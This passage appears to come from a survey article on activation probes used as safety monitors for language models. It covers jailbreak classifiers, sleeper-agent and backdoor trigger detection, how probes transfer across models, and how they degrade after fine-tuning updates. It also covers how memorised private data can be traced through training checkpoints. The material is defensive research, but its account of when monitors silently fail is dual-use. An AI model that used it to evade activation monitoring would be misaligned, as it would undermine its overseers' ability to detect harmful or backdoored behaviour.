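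Here z(t) is the raw score at token t. With a window of four and scores of 0, 0, 8 and 0, the average is 2, so one alarming word has less effect than a run of suspicious ones. Training also gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the label, so the probe can treat the start of a conversation as harmless even if the conversation later becomes harmful.

The probe screens all traffic. It passes suspicious conversations to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate language model trained as a classifier.

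Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic without letting it block answers. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier classifiers. It also took 40 times less compute than a version in which a single language model checked every exchange, and 8 times less than a two-stage system without probes.

People also spent more than 1,700 hours in total trying to defeat the system. Nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is a much harder test than a fixed list of jailbreaks, but its result, like the 0.05%, is for both stages together. The language model in the second stage may have prevented errors that the probe would have made alone.

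On a fixed set of jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that probes were about as robust as small language models trained as classifiers, and that combining the two worked better than using either alone. If the probe had detected only the text features that the classifier had already learned, combining them should have added little, so the probe seems to contribute something extra. That could still include patterns of wording that the classifier had missed.

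## Why do these methods need an already trained model?

Diehl Martinez and colleagues note that post-hoc probing usually depends on existing checkpoints. This is partly a matter of definition, since Gao and colleagues define post-hoc analysis as applying outside tools to a trained, fixed model. It also has practical causes, which matter to anyone hoping to catch a vulnerability before paying for a training run. Most of these vulnerabilities don't exist until training creates them, and a probe built for one model's hidden states may be useless on another's.

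### What an untrained network lacks

Before training, a transformer's weights are random numbers. The network has processed no documents, so it can't have memorised a phone number. It also hasn't learned to respond to a trigger, which takes poisoned examples, or to refuse requests, which takes safety training. An auditor who probed it would find none of these.

An untrained network has no tendency to follow instructions, but a probe on it might still score well by picking up on vocabulary, as the probes on randomised copies of BERT did.

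Many probes also need labels that can only come from a trained model's responses. For example, He and colleagues trained their detector for true private answers on answers that the model had got right or wrong. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, had each model respond to 1,000 prompts, used a separate model, Llama Guard, to label the responses as safe or unsafe, and trained probes to predict those labels. An untrained network would respond with random tokens, so the probe would have nothing to learn from. Even among the trained models they considered, several solved too few problems from a mathematics benchmark to train a probe for correct solutions, so they had to choose a different set of models for that task.

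Other labels describe only the input. For example, whether a web page contains an injected instruction doesn't depend on any model, so a developer can collect and label pages in advance and reuse them for every later model. But the developer can't train the probe until the trained model has produced hidden states for those pages.

### Why a probe fits one set of weights

Suppose a model's hidden states have two entries, and a probe subtracts the second from the first. A harmful prompt with the hidden state (3, 1) scores 2, and a harmless one with (1, 3) scores −2. Swapping the two entries throughout the network and rearranging the weights to match leaves the model's output text exactly the same, but the harmful prompt's hidden state becomes (1, 3), so the probe classifies it as harmless. Nothing in training favours one arrangement over the other, and two models trained separately will generally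 have different arrangements.

Bakker and Louizos confirmed this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same hidden state size. A probe trained on either model ran on the other without an error message but performed no better than chance.

Models with a common ancestor may be more alike, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's arrangement and may change it only a little. Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that MacDiarmid and colleagues' method for detecting triggers in sleeper agents carried over between agents with different hidden goals if both came from the same base model. It did not carry over between agents from different base models.

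### Probes after a model update

Developers often update a model after building a probe for it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to updated versions of those models. Some updates only rounded the weights to save memory. Others used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights frozen and trains small matrices to add to them. QLoRA does the same on a model with rounded weights.

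| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes left below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate from the weights | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Rounding is meant to preserve what the model computes, so it moves the hidden states very little. Fine-tuning has no such constraint.

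The results also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal data lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan suggests that fine details such as a phone number occupy minor directions in the hidden states, which fine-tuning easily disturbs. But two of the seven fine-tuned versions had been trained to rewrite text containing personal data, which probably made the personal-data probes look more fragile than they would after an unrelated update.

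These percentages come from 2,520 test cases, but those cases cover only 84 combinations of model, task and update, each tested at six layers with five slightly different probes. Duan's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat the cases as independent, though that error is far too small to explain the gap between rounding and fine-tuning.

In 42 cases, Duan retrained the probe on the updated model's hidden states, and the median case regained 98% of the lost AUC. The information was still there, but in a different direction. Another repair needs no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and gave the mapped states to the original probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard for a repair was lenient (regaining half of the lost AUC, or an AUC above 0.70), but the probes for personal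 data far exceeded it, reaching AUCs between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. To use this method, the developer must notice that the probe needs repair and still have the old checkpoint.

Tsatsos found much less damage, even though the training was much heavier. He trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model made by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The prompts came from XSTest, in which both safe and unsafe requests contain alarming words.

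| Base model | AUC on the base model | Change on the reasoning model | Rotation | Change on the chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

The rotation is the angle between two directions, each running from a model's average hidden state for safe prompts to its average for unsafe ones. Even a rotation of 35° has only a modest effect on a probe. If each class forms a round cloud of the same size, and rotation by an angle θ is the only change, the probe keeps a share cos θ of the distance between the classes. For 30° that share is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. On the reasoning models, the probes kept between 88% and 98%, more than expected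 from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's score, which depends on only one direction.

The number of alarms can change even when the AUC stays stable. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate dataset with many harmless prompts that sound harmful. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of those prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. A developer who kept the probe and its threshold after such an update could unknowingly block many more innocent users.

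The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Duan's most stable probes, which lost 0.05 in only 8% of cases, were also trained on XSTest. The probes for harmful requests that did worse used a different dataset. Tsatsos also selected the best layers for his probes, while Duan tested the same six layers throughout.

The choice of tokens may also matter. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the plain prompt, while Duan used the last token after adding the chat formatting, close to where the model begins its answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their later versions, using probes for the authorship of a text. Probes on the tokens of the text transferred between versions with little loss. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the later version decoded authorship less well than before in four of six model families,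 on at least one collection of texts. Similarly, in Duan's smaller check on 12 cases, probes on the model's response lost 0.082 in AUC, while probes on the prompt lost 0.030. A security probe on the suspicious text might therefore keep working across model versions better than one at the start of the answer, but none of these studies tested that directly.

### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

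Bakker and Louizos found a way around the problem of different arrangements. They choose a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and run them through both models. Each new text is then described by how far its hidden state is from each anchor's, measured as an angle:

s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

In the two-entry example, suppose an anchor has the hidden state (1, 0). The angle between it and the harmful prompt's hidden state, (3, 1), is about 18°. After the swap, the anchor is at (0, 1) and the prompt is at (1, 3), but the angle is the same. A probe trained on angles therefore works before and after the swap. The method joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, to avoid having to match layers between models.

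In their main tests, they took each probe from whichever other model's probe had transferred best among the models for which they already had labels. These are the average AUCs:

| What the probe predicts | Trained on the same model | Brought from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct solutions to mathematics problems | 0.818 | 0.780 |

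Some transfers failed. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the imported mathematics probe scored 0.52, barely above guessing, while probes trained on that model's own hidden states scored almost 0.79. The hidden states contained the information, but it related to the anchors differently. Transfer to weak models was also poor. A probe for the right answers to exam questions had an AUC of 0.948 when moved from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one, but did no better than chance in the other direction.

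The method doesn't need labels from the new model, but a developer without any labels can't tell whether the transfer worked. It still needs two trained models, one to build the probe and one to run it on.

### What can be found before training

Inversion is an exception to the rule that vulnerabilities are learned. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts give different hidden states, whether the weights are trained or randomly initialised. The designer of a split-inference service can therefore expect, before training the model, that its hidden states will identify users' prompts. Recovering a prompt still requires either the model's particular weights or examples of its hidden states.

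Faulty code is another exception. Kim and colleagues read six implementations of the chunked processing used in some hybrid models and found that two differed from the reference version. They used this to predict the leaks in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H described earlier, then confirmed both by running the models. They argue that this kind of correctness depends on the sequence of computations, not on particular weights. If so, a developer could run their test on a randomly initialised copy before training starts, using a text longer than one chunk. The test takes less than a second on an ordinary processor for a 135-million-parameter model.

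An early check would be very useful because such faults are easy to miss during training. Kim and colleagues built their test after one of their own models had three such faults, none of which caused an obvious anomaly in the usual training measurements.

Methods that read a model's weights without running it also need trained models. Khilar's method depends on about seven checkpoints instead of one, counting the base model and the clean versions used for comparison. Khilar also cites a weights-only detector that had to be calibrated on 400 clean and 100 poisoned fine-tunes for every base model.

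Some developers try to build the monitoring into the model instead. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B so that its predictions pass through a layer whose entries correspond to named concepts. They first labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts. They report that the extra layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters and that its benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing.

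With such a model, nobody has to train a probe for the listed concepts, but the developer has to write the list before training. The list could include "phone number", but it could include an attacker's secret trigger only if the developer had already found it. The concept layer, like any other layer, also contains nothing useful until the model has been trained.

### The price of finding a flaw late

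A probe can find a memorised phone number or a backdoor only after the developer has paid for training. Training Diehl Martinez and colleagues' 570-million-parameter model took 7,465 GPU-hours, or about 19 days on their 16 GPUs, and commercial models cost vastly more to train. Once a probe finds a problem, the developer can retrain without the offending data or try to repair the finished model. Repair is much cheaper but less certain. The phone numbers, for example, became accessible again through a reworded prompt.

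Retraining also requires knowing which data to remove, and a probe doesn't reveal that. It may show that a model reacts to a trigger without identifying the poisoned documents. It also doesn't explain why the model memorised one sentence and not another. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hubble* that it is hard to tell from a finished model whether a sentence was memorised because it was simple or because it appeared many times.

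Outsiders also have to get at the hidden states in the first place. An auditor has roughly four ways to use probes:

- **Study a model with public weights.** This gives complete freedom, but the results may not apply to a closed model.
- **Work inside the developer's systems.** This is the "de facto white-box" access described earlier.
- **Send the developer a procedure to run.** The developer trains and runs the probe and returns only the scores, which the auditor has to trust.
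- **Build the probe on an open model and transfer it.** With Bakker and Louizos's anchors, the developer would only need to run the anchor texts and the test prompts. The auditor would never receive the weights or the users' data.

The last route is the least tested. When both the prompts and the model were new, as they would be in an audit, the AUC for unsafe responses was 0.80 going from one dataset to the other and 0.65 in the reverse direction. With results like these, an auditor might use the method to choose which conversations to inspect, but couldn't use it to conclude that a model is safe.

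Outsiders rarely get the access needed to work inside the developer's systems. Access to one release also isn't enough to audit the next. Duan's results suggest that an auditor should test every probe again after a fine-tuning update.

### Checkpoints saved during training

A few research groups publish checkpoints from the course of training as well as the final one. An auditor can then look for the moment when a vulnerability appeared. Four suites of small and medium-sized models differ in what they offer:

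| Suite | Saved during training | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Weights | Public |
| OLMo | Weights | Public |
| Pico | Weights, optimizer state, some internal values and gradients, and the text that produced them | Public |
| Hubble | Weights | Public, with private-style texts inserted at known rates |

The optimizer state is the running record that the training software needs to resume from a checkpoint. Gradients show how training was about to change the model.

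Diehl Martinez and colleagues, who made Pico, call the Pythia and OLMo checkpoints static because they don't include internal values recorded during training. This matters less to security researchers than it sounds, because they can recompute hidden states from any saved checkpoint, including Pythia's, by running text through it. They can also recompute gradients if they have the right batch of text. Pico spares them this work and preserves the exact batch.

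Pico's recordings are also limited to text chosen beforehand, either the current training batch or a fixed test batch. If nobody put a trigger in the test batch, the recordings are unlikely to show how the model handled it, and the researcher still has to load the checkpoint and attach hooks. By default, Pico records the value and output matrices of the attention heads and one MLP matrix in each layer, but not queries, keys or attention patterns, so studying attention also means running the checkpoint again.

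The storage adds up quickly. For the 570-million-parameter model, each checkpoint takes 7.5 GB and the recordings another 2 GB. At the default interval of 1,000 steps, a run of 125,000 steps produces 125 checkpoints:

125 × (7.5 + 2) GB = 1,187.5 GB, or about 1.2 TB

The weights alone are enough for probing. At 2 bytes per weight, they would take about 1.1 GB per checkpoint, or 143 GB for the whole run. For a 70-billion-parameter model, 125 copies of the weights would take 17.5 TB.

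Even this schedule shows only roughly when an event happened. Between two checkpoints, the Pico model trains on about 2 billion tokens, or a million sequences of 2,048 tokens. If a phone number is missing from one checkpoint and present in the next, the document responsible could be in any of those sequences. If the training data is public, a researcher can search them for the number, but a backdoor with an unknown trigger would be much harder to trace.

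The weights change throughout training, so a researcher also has to decide whether to train a new probe at every checkpoint. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tests whether a probe trained on an early checkpoint can predict if later checkpoints will answer benchmark questions correctly. One probe design, trained on OLMo 3 at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. On Apertus-8B, a probe trained at step 400,000 had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. A second design's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later OLMo 3 checkpoints.

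The first result doesn't establish that the link between hidden states and correct answers belongs to the architecture regardless of the weights, as the paper infers. All the checkpoints of a run come from the same initial weights, so they can share an arrangement that a separately trained model of the same design wouldn't have. The probe might also have learned which questions are easy, and that changes little during training.

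### Following private text through training

For Hubble, Wei and colleagues saved checkpoints and also chose what the models would have the chance to memorise. They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. In each pair, the standard model trained on ordinary web text, and the perturbed model trained on the same text with extra passages inserted. These passages were biographies, court cases, chats, book extracts and test questions. The biographies follow a template with nine details, such as a birthday, an email address and a university.

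Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Simple and complicated passages were therefore equally likely to be repeated many times, so the effect of repetition can be measured separately from that of complexity. Before inserting the passages, they removed 7,540 web documents that already matched one of them. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

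The models were tested from outside, by being asked to complete a biography or choose the right detail from a list. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography in the training data were enough for an attacker who already knew most of it to get nearly every missing detail. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. With the same number of copies, the model trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorised less, so the additional text had diluted the private data.

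The timing experiment used six more 1-billion-parameter models, each trained with the passages inserted during only one half or one quarter of training. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter, the final model showed no sign of having memorised them. Saved checkpoints show that the model memorised them at first, then forgot them as training continued without them. When the passages appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run.

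Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training, which is promising but does not yet guarantee privacy. They tested timing only on the smaller model size, and they describe their tests as a lower bound on what a model has memorised. A passage that the model no longer produces might still leave a trace in its hidden states. Hubble would be well suited to checking this, because a researcher could probe the checkpoint from just after the first quarter of training and then the final one.

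It would also provide the clean test that the membership attacks on hidden states and attention lacked, because a random draw decided which passages the model trained on. The standard model offers another check because it never trained on any of the inserted passages, so a method that labels them as members must be responding to the text itself. Wei and colleagues tried several existing attacks on the largest perturbed model and found that passages were easier to identify as members when the model had trained on more copies of them.

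The random insertions help isolate the effect of a particular text, which a series of checkpoints can't do alone. If a Pythia model starts to complete a phone number at a certain checkpoint, the timing suggests a cause, but the change might have come from a related document or from the model's general improvement. In Hubble, the researchers inserted the text themselves, and the standard model shows what would have happened without it.

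Backdoors allow a similar approach, because the researchers who plant them control the training data. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did this on a small scale by comparing detectors at two stages of fine-tuning. But a backdoor's trace can remain after the behaviour is gone, as it did in Khilar's model after further training destroyed the backdoor. An auditor with only the final checkpoint would have correctly identified an old trigger but could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it still worked.
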